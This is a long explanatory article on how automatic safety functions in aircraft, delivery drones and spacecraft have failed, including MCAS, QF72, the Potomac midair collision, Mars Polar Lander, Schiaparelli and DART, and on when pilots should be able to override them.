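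Boeing's simulator tests omitted the hardest part of the pilots' task. Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause this in flight, or the other warnings that sensor would set off.

On October 29, 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. As the airplane left the runway near Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake, a warning that the wings are about to lose lift. The crew also received messages that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. It did so again more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the crew countered it nearly every time.

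The pilots of Lion Air Flight 610 never found out what was pushing the airplane's nose down. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, describes how the captain asked the first officer to perform the memorized steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer took about four minutes to find the checklist, which could not have solved the problem. The manuals did not mention MCAS, the software that was moving the nose. A message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed should have appeared, but a software error suppressed it on airplanes without an optional indicator.

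Near the end, the captain handed over control without explaining how much he had been trimming the nose up. In one activation, MCAS moved the trim from 5.4 to 3.4 units in eight seconds, which is one unit in the four seconds that Boeing allowed and two and a half units in ten seconds. The first officer restored only 0.2 units. Eventually the first officer was pulling with 103 pounds of force, but the airplane kept descending and crashed, killing all 189 people aboard.

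KNKT also criticizes the crew's coordination and the first officer's training. But another Lion Air crew had faced the same fault on the airplane's previous flight, and ThePrint reports that they needed three minutes and 40 seconds, 55 times the assumed four seconds, to recognize the problem and stop MCAS. They switched off the electric trim and landed safely.

After the crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the symptoms of a faulty sensor and told pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. The change kept the crew as the backup and was meant to make them better informed. Four months later, on March 10, 2019, the same kind of fault occurred on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302.

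This crew did discuss the cutout switches, and the flight data indicate that they used them after the second activation. Recognizing the fault and following the correct procedure was not enough, because by then the airplane was so badly out of trim that they had to keep pulling hard and could barely hold it level. The data indicate that the electric trim was on again about half a minute before impact. The pilots made two brief nose-up inputs, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. All 157 people aboard died.

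In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. For the 737 MAX and other airliners, it asked that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond immediately consider all the warnings those pilots might face. It also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing those assumptions and to require displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action.

The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020 with a revised MCAS. It compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot move the stabilizer further than pilots can counter with the column. Crews also had to train in a simulator. With these changes, the speed of the pilots' response matters much less, which is more dependable than asking them to be faster. The FAA's 2024 guidance keeps its general allowance for a timely crew response.

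### Remote pilots

A pilot on the ground has to complete the same four steps, and the picture and the pilot's command must also travel over a radio link. If the link runs through a satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometers up, each takes about a quarter of a second to arrive. Encoding the video and processing the command add to the delay. An aircraft flying at 100 meters per second travels about 50 meters during the half second of signal travel alone.

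Delay can also make a pilot's corrections harmful. Suppose a drone is rocking from side to side once every two seconds, and the pilot pushes against each tilt as it appears on the screen. With a half-second delay, each push arrives a quarter of a cycle late, when the drone is passing through level and already rolling in the direction of the push, so the push makes the rocking worse. For this reason, the aircraft usually stabilizes itself, and the remote pilot gives it a heading, height or destination.

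Remote pilots also have a harder time noticing a failure. Boeing expected pilots to recognize an MCAS failure from the moving trim wheel, the heavier column and the change in flight path. A remote pilot feels no force, vibration or sudden drop unless the designers reproduce these at the control station. A fault that a pilot aboard would feel at once may appear to a remote pilot only as a number starting to change.

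Designers therefore cannot assume that a response time measured in a cockpit also holds at a control station. Londner and Moss noted in 2017 that large drones would have to carry systems to detect and avoid other aircraft, and that no one had yet decided how much of the response would be automatic. If five seconds is already an optimistic time for pilots aboard to respond to TCAS, a remote pilot is a poor last defense near other traffic. When a propeller blade came off the prototype air taxi at Cotswold, the remote pilot had three seconds before the aircraft hit the ground.

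### When automation is the backup

Emergency autoland reverses the usual roles by making the automation the backup for a pilot who cannot fly. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020, starts when a passenger presses a button or when it detects that the pilot is unable to fly, according to NewsNation's *Autonomous system successfully lands plane at Colorado airport*. It then chooses an airport, taking account of weather, fuel and runway length, and broadcasts its plan by radio. It flies the approach, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

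Autoland was first used in a real emergency on December 20, 2025, according to Garmin (Sweeney and Ali, 2025, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system*). A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The airplane landed itself safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

The automated radio message gave "pilot incapacitation" as the reason, and early reports repeated this. But the operator said both pilots had remained conscious and capable throughout, according to Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane but Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025). Particle's news summary, *Colorado King Air Uses Garmin Autoland to Complete First Real-World Emergency Landing*, adds that Autoland engaged after the pressure loss and that the pilots put on oxygen masks and chose to let it continue.

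Official statements from the days after the landing do little to confirm or refute the operator's account. The FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that it was investigating, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*. The NTSB was still deciding whether to investigate. If the operator's account is right, the flight showed that Autoland can complete a landing in real service while pilots who could step in are watching, but not how well it detects actual incapacitation.

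Autoland also has much more time than TCAS or a terrain recovery. An airplane in cruise with an unconscious pilot can usually keep flying for many minutes, so the system can prompt the pilot, wait for an answer and prompt again before it takes over. If it takes over unnecessarily, a healthy pilot can disconnect it. Auto GCAS also protects an unconscious pilot, but it may have only a moment to act, so it cannot prompt the pilot first.

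### Should the pilot always be able to override?

Pilots generally want final authority over their aircraft, and the history of the 737 MAX supports their view. A pilot can see that the sky is clear and the airplane is flying normally when a broken sensor indicates otherwise. The Lion Air crew that survived did so by switching off the electric trim. Boeing had earlier fitted a version of MCAS to a military tanker, the KC-46, and the House committee notes that pilots could deactivate that version by pulling back on the stick. The same action did not stop MCAS on the 737 MAX.

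The case against letting pilots override Auto GCAS at any time comes from its flight tests, where the test team at first allowed this. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research center, quotes Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, as saying that even a slight override in the wrong direction could take the jet below its minimum height, and that the jet lost hundreds of feet from an override of only 0.3 seconds.

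Speed alone makes that loss plausible. The F-16 over Arizona fell at an average of more than 900 feet per second, or about 270 feet in 0.3 seconds. A push in the wrong direction loses more altitude, because the recovery then has to undo it. No pilot can recognize and correct a mistake in 0.3 seconds, so a startled hand movement could defeat a recovery that was working.

The team solved this by restricting how the pilot can override the system, so that an accidental nudge has no effect. During a recovery, Auto GCAS ignores the pilot's roll and yaw commands. The pilot can pull up harder, within the limits of the wing, and can still deliberately switch the system off with a paddle at the base of the stick or by pushing the stick forward with 19 pounds of force.

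Letting pilots stop the system settles much of the dispute over final authority, because most pilots who insist on that authority want to be able to stop a faulty system, not to steer during a correct recovery. This works for Auto GCAS partly because a recovery is short, and a mistaken one at a safe height does little harm. MCAS kept acting for minutes, so its pilots needed an obvious way to stop it that left the airplane controllable.

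A mistaken activation close to the ground is harder to deal with. The pilot may have two or three seconds to realize that the system is wrong, and a disconnect switch is of little use until then. Designers therefore have to either prevent the mistake, for example by comparing two sensors before the system may act, or limit the system's authority so that even a late response is enough.

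## How have automatic functions on aircraft failed when seconds counted?

A second sensor or a limit on a system's authority mainly protects against the system acting when it should not. Automatic functions have also failed to respond to real danger, taken the wrong action and handed over control at a bad moment. These failures need different remedies.

Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one method for finding such failures in advance, and Alves and colleagues apply it to the lowering of landing gear. Engineers using STPA ask how each command a system can give could cause harm if it never comes, comes when it should not, comes too early or too late, ends too soon or lasts too long. The classification below builds on that list. It separates needless actions from wrong ones and adds unsafe handovers, because a computer or person taking over with seconds left may have no time to recover.

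| Failure | What happens | Usual causes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | The danger is real and the function does nothing | An inhibit or mode that does not fit the situation; a sensor that cannot detect the danger | TCAS gives no resolution advisory close to the ground |
| Late action | The right action begins after the last moment when it could work | A missed deadline in sensing, filtering or computing; a trigger set too late | An automatic brake set for a dry road engages on a wet one |
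| Needless action | The function acts without any danger, or keeps acting after the danger has passed | Bad sensor data; a model too coarse to tell danger from normal flying | MCAS pushes the nose down because one sensor reads too high |
| Wrong action | Something must be done, but the function does something else | A wrong model of the situation, often after damage the designers did not foresee | Software slows two healthy propellers after another one breaks |
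| Action stopped too soon | The right action begins but ends before the danger has passed | A brief loss of data; a timer, mode change or accidental override | A stick movement of 0.3 seconds interrupts an Auto GCAS recovery |
| Unsafe handover | Control passes to a computer or person unable to continue safely | Too little time or information for the receiver; a fault that both share | An autopilot disconnects close to the ground and leaves the pilots with a badly trimmed airplane |

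A fault shared by several components can cause any of these failures, and adding a spare, the usual remedy, does not protect against it. Besides nuisance activations, needless actions include *erroneous activations*, which come from a fault or a wrong input. Moving the trigger can reduce nuisance activations but does little about a sensor that falsely indicates danger.

The airliner systems in the cases below, including TCAS, follow fixed rules and use no machine learning. The official cause of the Amazon drone crashes of December 2024 is a false altitude reading after a software update, and the published accounts do not mention a learned function.

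### Qantas Flight 72: a gap in a filter

On October 7, 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's accident investigator, describes how one of the airplane's three air data inertial reference units began sending false values in short bursts, or spikes. These units supply the flight control computers with measurements such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack.

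One of the two autopilots disconnected. The captain switched to the other, but the faulty unit kept sending spikes. These set off false warnings that the airplane was both about to stall and flying too fast, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine*. Two minutes after the first spikes, the flight control computers pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, FlightGlobal reports, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured.

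When the angle of attack gets so high that the wings are about to lose lift, the A330's computers lower the nose without waiting for the pilots. This saves time in a real stall, but here the airplane was not stalling. The computers acted on a false reading before the pilots had a chance to reject it.

The other two units worked correctly throughout. For most measurements, the computers used the middle of the three values, which a single bad unit cannot corrupt. For angle of attack, they averaged the values from two of the units and relied on a filter to remove spikes. When a reading jumped away from the others, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then returned to the current reading. A single short spike would be over by then, but if a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers began to accept new readings, they treated it as real.

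According to the ATSB report quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, the filter was "generally very effective," and this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340 in which the gap led to a pitch-down. That is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, which is within the limit for a hazardous failure condition but about 36 times the limit for a catastrophic one. One event is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but it shows how long such a design error can stay hidden, since the unit had to fail in a rare way and the spikes then had to arrive at the wrong interval.

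Airbus required bad data to be filtered out, but the filter worked only if a spike did not recur at a particular moment. Airbus had no requirement to tolerate repeated spikes from a unit that still labeled its data as valid, a possibility that its safety assessment in the early 1990s had not fully considered.

Airbus redesigned how the computers process angle of attack so that they don't act on such spikes, whatever the cause. The ATSB never found what set off the spikes. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reports that the ATSB considered interference from a nearby naval radio station unlikely, although another Qantas airplane had a similar fault in the same area two months later.

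### The JetBlue A320: a fix before the cause was known

The cause of a similar upset in 2025 is less certain. On October 30, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising from Cancun to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped without pilot input. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a preliminary notice from the French accident investigator, says the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The crew diverted to Tampa.

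The NTSB at first reported 10 injuries, but its preliminary report of January 2026 lists 18 passengers and four cabin crew with minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. The airplane dropped about 100 feet in four to five seconds. At a steady rate, that would require a downward acceleration of less than half of gravity's, which would not lift anyone off the floor. The injuries suggest that the acceleration was greater than that at first.

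The elevator aileron computers (ELACs) were suspected of causing the sudden descent. An A320 has two, and either can move the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. According to a service report described in AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025), the second ELAC was faulty and mechanics had replaced it.

American and French investigators said in early notices that the pitch-down probably occurred while control was switching from one ELAC to the other. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that Airbus said in late November that "intense solar radiation" might have caused a malfunction. A high-energy particle can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back, corrupting a value without damaging hardware. Both explanations could be true, since corrupted data in one computer could prompt a switch to the other.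 Experts disagree about the root cause, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*.

The two explanations suggest different failures. If one ELAC acted on corrupted data, the pitch-down was an erroneous activation, and the computer needed to detect the corruption before moving the elevators. If the switch between computers moved the elevators, it was an unsafe handover, and the second computer needed to match the first one's command before taking over. NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial archive, lists the investigation as being at the factual report stage, when the NTSB sets out evidence but does not give a probable cause. It is therefore too early to say which requirement was missing and which was present but wrong.

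On November 28, Airbus told operators to replace ELACs running software version L104 with ones running L103+, AeroInside reports, and European and American regulators made the change mandatory without waiting for a full explanation. About 545 airplanes in the United States needed it. Reverting to an earlier version is quick because airlines already have experience with it, and doing so may remove the danger even if the explanation is incomplete. However, it also gives up any improvements in the newer version.

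### Amazon's delivery drones: landed at 217 feet

On December 16, 2024, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone on a test flight in Pendleton, Oregon, switched off its six propellers 217 feet above the ground. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. Ignoring air resistance, an object dropped from 217 feet hits the ground after 3.7 seconds at about 80 miles per hour. To save the drone, the software would have had to detect its error, restart the propellers and stop the fall within that time.

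The drones' software had registered a landing. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg article based on NTSB documents, attributes this to false readings from the drones' lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. The NTSB's record, as copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update.

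Sources disagree on whether rain played a part. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. The evidence for the false altitude and the update is therefore much stronger than the evidence for rain.

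Cutting power after touchdown is a sensible requirement because spinning propellers can injure people nearby. The error was in how the software detected touchdown. A drone cannot drop 217 feet in an instant, so the software should have treated a sudden reading of zero height as a sensor fault. It should also have required confirmation from a different type of sensor before cutting power. False touchdown signals have also destroyed spacecraft.

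Amazon's previous drone model, the MK27, had switches on its underside that the ground pressed in on landing. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the drone's software confirmed a landing only when two of three sensors agreed, according to Futurism's *Droning On*. This is not an NTSB finding, but it is plausible that a switch would have prevented the crashes, since nothing presses on it in mid-air. Voting among sensors helps less when they share a fault. If two of the three were lidars running the same bad update, they could outvote a working switch.

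The two drones also shared a fault. They had the same update, so their failures were not independent, and the first crash was a strong sign that the second drone was in danger. If each drone had instead had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a flight, both would fail on a given pair of flights only once in a million. After the crashes, Amazon paused its experimental flights to change the software, though it said the crashes were not the "primary reason" for the pause.

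Another MK30 accident happened on February 21, 2025, while Amazon was testing the drone's contingency landing function, again in Pendleton. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes how the test team placed a cart in the delivery area and an employee flew another drone above the MK30 as it hovered there. This blocked the obvious ways out, up and down. The flight ended in a collision that caused substantial damage.

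In October 2025, two MK30 drones hit the same crane within minutes of each other. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, argued that this pointed to a systemic problem. The NTSB opened a review, and the press accounts do not establish why the drones failed to avoid the crane or whether a learned function was involved. In both December 2024 and October 2025, a second drone crashed minutes after the first. A rule that automatically grounds the other drones after an unexplained crash might prevent the second crash in cases like these. Such a rule matters more as fleets grow. Amazon wants to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030, according to FLYING, and at that volume even one crash per million deliveries would mean 500 crashes a year.

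### Washington: the warning that stops near the ground

On the night of January 29, 2025, a regional jet landing at Reagan National Airport and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) mainly blames the FAA for placing a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, and the air traffic system for relying too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. The limits of the warning systems also contributed.

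| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 | A conflict alert starts on the controller's radar display |
| 20 | At 448 feet, the jet's TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic"; the aircraft are about one nautical mile apart |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but a crew member presses the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocks part of the message |
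| 15 | The helicopter's instructor pilot reports an aircraft in sight and asks to keep clear of it visually |
| 6 | The jet levels its wings for the runway at 341 feet |
| About 1 | The jet's pilots pull up hard at 313 feet |

TCAS worked as designed. It normally gives a *traffic advisory*, which tells pilots to look for another aircraft, and then a *resolution advisory* if the danger grows. But it gives no resolution advisories below 900 feet when an airplane is descending, or below 1,100 feet when it is climbing (Wagner, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). The jet was already at half the 900-foot limit when the first alert came.

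That left the pilots with a warning they could do little about. They were trained not to maneuver on a traffic advisory alone. The voice alert did not give the helicopter's position, and the symbols on a TCAS display do not show which way an aircraft is heading. The crew would have had to study the display and then search for the helicopter against the city lights while turning toward the runway at low altitude. When investigators asked five of the airline's pilots at what height resolution advisories stop, only one knew.

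The designers of TCAS chose these limits to reduce nuisance alerts, which are a problem near airports. Around Reagan National, airplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month between October 2021 and December 2024. Most of these encounters were probably harmless, because the pilots could see each other or were flying on diverging paths. A system that told pilots to climb in many such encounters would cause needless go-arounds in crowded airspace, and crews might start to ignore it.

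ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, may make a better trade-off. Simulations of the accident showed that its version for airliners, ACAS Xa, would have given a traffic advisory eight seconds earlier. But ACAS Xa has the same height limits as TCAS, so it would not have told the crew to climb either. When investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet in the simulation, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90 percent.

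This is good evidence that the current limit prevented a useful advisory, but weaker evidence that 300 feet is the right limit. The jet was at 313 feet about a second before the collision, so a slightly lower collision would have fallen outside the simulated limit. The benefit also depends on the crew following the advisory. Most importantly, a simulation of one accident cannot show how many needless advisories the change would cause in normal operations.

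Better information could help without any change to the limits. The investigators simulated a system that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and announces where the traffic is. It would have announced "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" to the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, about 40 seconds earlier than the actual warning. The helicopter's pilots carried tablets with an application that could have alerted them 48 seconds before the collision, but the sound did not go to their helmets, and they could not have heard it over the cabin noise.

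The jet lacked a warning that told its pilots where to look, and the height limit was suited to older technology. Neither had changed when the NTSB published its report in January 2026, but the FAA had removed the dangerous section of the helicopter route and restricted the use of certain runways during helicopter flights. The industry had completed the standard for ACAS Xa in 2018, but no airline was using the system, partly because European regulators did not accept it until March 2025. The NTSB says ACAS X uses probabilistic models based on machine learning, unlike the TCAS aboard the jet.

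In its February 2026 letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2026) asks for ACAS X on both new and existing airliners and for spoken warnings that give the other aircraft's position. It also asks the FAA to study whether lowering the height limits is feasible, and to require lower limits only if the study finds that they are safe.

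## How have spacecraft failed when nobody could step in?

The jet's pilots over the Potomac pulled up in the last second, but it was too late. A robotic lander has no pilot, and people on Earth may be too far away to take over. When the European lander Schiaparelli reached Mars in October 2016, its radio signals took almost ten minutes to reach Earth, but the planned descent lasted less than six minutes.

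A lander also gets only one attempt, because once it has released its parachute it cannot climb away and try again. After the Qantas upset, Airbus could correct the spike filter on its whole fleet, but a lander's touchdown software is used only once, in conditions that engineers can only partly reproduce on Earth.

A docking spacecraft usually has time to retreat, so a collision needs an explanation other than lack of time. During a launch there are only seconds to react, and a rocket that goes off course endangers people below as well as itself. As far as the published accounts show, all the software in this section follows fixed rules and does not use machine learning.

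### Safe mode in the wrong place

A spacecraft that detects a serious fault normally enters *safe mode*. It switches off everything it does not need, turns its solar panels toward the Sun and waits for instructions from Earth. This works very well between planets, because a spacecraft usually loses nothing by coasting for an extra day while engineers study the fault.

The same response can destroy a spacecraft during a descent. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999, needed about five and a half minutes to get from the top of the atmosphere to the ground. A one-minute computer restart would have taken up almost a fifth of that time, perhaps including the moment to open the parachute. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at JPL, which managed the mission, lists a processor reset among the faults that could have stopped the landing sequence, though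 it found no evidence of one.

Engineers therefore usually disable the general safe mode before a landing and keep only quick, narrow responses. Mars Polar Lander, for example, could still switch to a backup radio unit. Another solution is to restart the computer and drop less important tasks. Apollo 11's guidance computer did this within seconds when it became overloaded during the 1969 Moon landing, then resumed guiding the descent.

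A quick restart does not help if the computer is working properly but has the wrong altitude.

### Mars Polar Lander: a touchdown in mid-air

Mars Polar Lander had a magnetic sensor in each of its three legs to detect touchdown, so the software could shut down the descent engines. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and registered a touchdown after two positive readings in a row from any one leg.

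The legs unfolded while the lander was still hanging from its parachute, and the jolt could set off a sensor. In JPL's tests, these false signals typically lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covered two readings, and one of 10 to 20 milliseconds could, depending on its timing.

The software could not shut down the engines until the radar detected an altitude of 40 meters, about a minute after the legs unfolded, but it stored the false touchdown in the meantime. At 40 meters, it checked whether the sensor was stuck in the "on" position. The jolt was long over, so the sensor correctly indicated no touchdown and passed the check. Shutdown was now allowed, and the stored touchdown was enough to trigger it. One extra line of code to clear the stored value would have prevented this.

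At 40 meters the lander was descending at about 13 meters per second. Without its engines, it would have hit the ground a little over two seconds later at about 22 meters per second, nine times the intended speed.

The engineers had written a system requirement that should have prevented the shutdown. It prohibited any use of the sensor data until the lander was near the surface, but it did not mention false signals. The software requirements omitted it, so the programmers did not implement it and the testers did not test it. Problems on earlier missions had led to another requirement, that the software start reading the sensors before entry to keep the computer's workload constant. This early reading exposed the software to the jolt.

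The project had several chances to find the error:

- In June 1997, a test of the legs produced the false signals. Two weeks later, the programmers reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors.
- In June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors were wired incorrectly and gave no signal. The technicians fixed the wiring and pushed on the footpads to check it, but did not unfold the legs again.
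- Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior specialists identified a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure. The contractor's description of the software satisfied them.

An engineer finally found the error by accident while testing the next lander. He pressed the simulated-touchdown button too early and released it, and the engines later shut down prematurely.

The lander sent no data during its descent, so this explanation is an inference. The board had "little doubt" about it, because most of the leg tests produced a signal long enough to shut down the engines. But the inference assumes that the lander was still working properly at 40 meters. The board considered other failures plausible, including a loss of control and a landing on too steep a slope. Its main recommendation for the next lander was to transmit data throughout the descent.

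### Schiaparelli: below ground at 3.7 kilometers

Schiaparelli did transmit during its descent, so the evidence about its loss is much stronger. According to *ExoMars 2016*, the European Space Agency's inquiry report (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the trouble began when the parachute opened and the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor raised a flag, and while the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the highest measurable rate, when it was swinging back and forth.

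The resulting error was about 165 degrees, so the software estimated that the lander was almost upside down. A steady turn of 165 degrees per second would produce that error in one second. The project team believed that the flag lasted only 15 milliseconds, which would have added an error of 2.5 degrees at the same rate. Nobody had measured how long the flag actually lasted when the sensor was accepted.

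The radar then measured the distance to the ground correctly. To convert this distance into an altitude, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the beam's estimated angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 kilometers became an altitude of about −3.6 kilometers.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 125 | The parachute opens, and soon afterwards the rotation sensor reaches its limit |
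| 85 | The lander drops its front heat shield |
| 69 | The radar switches on |
| 42 | The software starts using the radar distances, although they conflict with its other data |
| 39 | The lander releases its parachute and back shell |
| 37 | The thrusters start |
| 34 | The thrusters stop at an altitude of about 3.7 kilometers |
| 0 | The lander hits Mars at about 150 meters per second |

The software detected the conflict, but after five seconds it used the radar anyway, because the lander could not land without it. That rule was sensible for cases where the radar was in doubt, but the designers had not considered that the attitude estimate might be wrong instead. As a result, the software combined a correct distance with an impossible angle.

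The rule for stopping the thrusters worsened the effect of the lander's wrong height estimate. It added the lander's kinetic and potential energy, and stopped the thrusters when the total fell below a threshold. The estimated height of −3.6 kilometers contributed about −13,000 joules per kilogram, and even a speed of 100 meters per second would have added only 5,000. The thrusters therefore stopped after three seconds, when they should have fired for about 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*.

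People on Earth had no time to help, but the software had more than 80 seconds between the first wrong attitude estimate and the release of the parachute. The inquiry recommended simple checks, such as rejecting a negative altitude or a drop from 3.7 kilometers to below ground in a second. Checks alone would not have saved the lander, because it also needed another way to land. The inquiry thought a backup method was possible, since the software could have used the radar to estimate the lander's tilt.

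Tolker-Nielsen writes that if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, Schiaparelli would probably have landed safely, and nobody would have discovered the poor parachute model or the missing checks. The next mission would then have had the same weaknesses.

### Three lunar landings that lacked a usable altitude

On April 25, 2023, a lander built by the Japanese company ispace was approaching its landing site inside the Moon's Atlas crater. As it crossed the rim, the terrain below dropped and the measured altitude jumped by about three kilometers. The measurement was correct, but a software filter rejected readings too far from the lander's own estimate. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor from then on (ispace, 2023).

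The lander was still five kilometers above the surface when its calculated altitude reached zero, SpaceNews reports. It kept descending at less than one meter per second until it ran out of fuel, according to the newsletter Moon Monday. An object dropped from five kilometers above the Moon falls for about 80 seconds and hits the surface at roughly 130 meters per second.

Like the spike filter on the Qantas A330, the filter on ispace's lander was meant to protect against a bad sensor, but it rejected true readings, whereas the A330's let false ones through. A better filter would have used a map of the terrain, because a lander's measured altitude can jump three kilometers when the ground beneath it drops, even though the lander cannot climb that far in a moment.

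The company had moved the landing site to Atlas during the project. Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation* reports that the software was not designed for the change in height at the rim, and that the simulations did not reveal the problem. The filter may have been reasonable for the original site, so the company should have reassessed whether it was safe when the site changed.

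ispace's second lander, Resilience, crashed on June 5, 2025, for nearly the opposite reason. This time the software was ready to use the laser rangefinder, but the rangefinder delivered its first valid distances too late. The company had expected them from about three kilometers up, and they came only below one kilometer. In its last transmissions, the lander was about 190 meters up and still falling at 42 meters per second. To stop in that distance, it would have had to slow down by 4.6 meters per second every second while also supporting its own weight, which takes almost four times the thrust needed to hover. Better filtering could not have helped, because there was nothing to filter.

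Athena, a lander built by the American company Intuitive Machines, landed near the lunar south pole on March 6, 2025, but ended up on its side in a crater, about 250 meters from its target. The company blamed noisy readings from the laser altimeter, the long shadows near the pole, and craters that looked different from how they appeared on its maps, which were made from pictures taken at a much greater height. It published a summary rather than a full inquiry and did not say how much each problem contributed. A second altimeter of the same type might have suffered from the same noise. For its next lander, the company planned to add altimeters of different types and a speed sensor that does not depend on sunlight.

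### What Perseverance checked

NASA's Perseverance rover landed in Mars's Jezero crater in February 2021, among cliffs, boulders and sand that earlier missions would have avoided. While the spacecraft hung from its parachute, it used *terrain-relative navigation* to find its position. A camera photographed the ground, and the computer matched landmarks in the pictures with a map made from orbit. Within about ten seconds, this reduced the uncertainty in its position from roughly three kilometers to about 40 meters. The computer then chose a safe spot within reach, using a second map on which people had marked the hazards.

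The software looked for many landmarks in each picture, so it did not depend on any one of them. It discarded any match that put the spacecraft in a different place from the others, as confusing one boulder with a similar one would. A radar measured height and speed independently of the camera.

The design also allowed the spacecraft to land if the navigation failed to produce a valid position. It would have landed as the Curiosity rover did in 2012, without steering around hazards. The project's engineers estimated the chance of landing safely at Jezero at 80 to 85 percent without the new system and 99 percent with it. The successful landing showed that the matching worked on real Martian terrain, which tests on Earth could not fully establish, but one success cannot confirm the 99 percent estimate.

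Perseverance also detected touchdown more robustly than Mars Polar Lander. It landed on cables below a rocket-powered frame, which needed much less thrust once the ground took the rover's weight. The software waited for this drop in thrust to persist before it cut the cables, so a jolt lasting a few milliseconds could not trigger the cut.

### DART: a docking test without a radio receiver for commands

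On April 15, 2005, NASA's DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) spacecraft collided with MUBLCOM, an old communications satellite it was practicing approaching. DART's designers had left out any way to receive commands because they considered this consistent with a demonstration of autonomy, according to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*. Ground operators noticed navigation problems hours before the collision, while DART still had time to back away, but they could not order it to do so.

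The problems began with a satellite navigation receiver that measured DART's speed wrongly by about 0.6 meters per second, an error that can move an estimated position by more than 100 meters in three minutes. Whenever the estimated and measured positions differed too much, the software discarded its estimate and restarted from the receiver's data, including the wrong speed, so the estimate drifted again. This cycle repeated about every three minutes, and DART wasted propellant on needless corrections.

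The design did not meet the requirement to tolerate a speed error of two meters per second, which was more than three times the actual error. The team had known about the receiver's error but never installed the correction, and its simulator modeled the receiver's speed measurements as perfect. Late in development, the team also changed how much weight the software gave to its own estimate compared with the measurements, without testing the change properly. NASA found that the cycle would have ended with the original setting.

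As DART neared the MUBLCOM satellite, it was supposed to start measuring the distance between them with a laser sensor. These measurements would start only if DART passed through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 meters in radius, 200 meters behind the satellite. DART missed the sphere by less than two meters. From then on, the sensor gave DART an accurate direction to MUBLCOM but not the distance, so DART steered straight at the satellite without knowing how close it was.

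DART's collision avoidance function activated 83 seconds before impact, but it used the same faulty navigation data. At impact, DART was approaching MUBLCOM at 1.5 meters per second, while its software calculated that it was 130 meters away and slowly retreating. An independent distance sensor could have revealed the danger. A command from the ground to retreat might also have prevented the collision, and there was time to send one. Both spacecraft survived, and MUBLCOM returned to operation.

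### Destroying a rocket automatically

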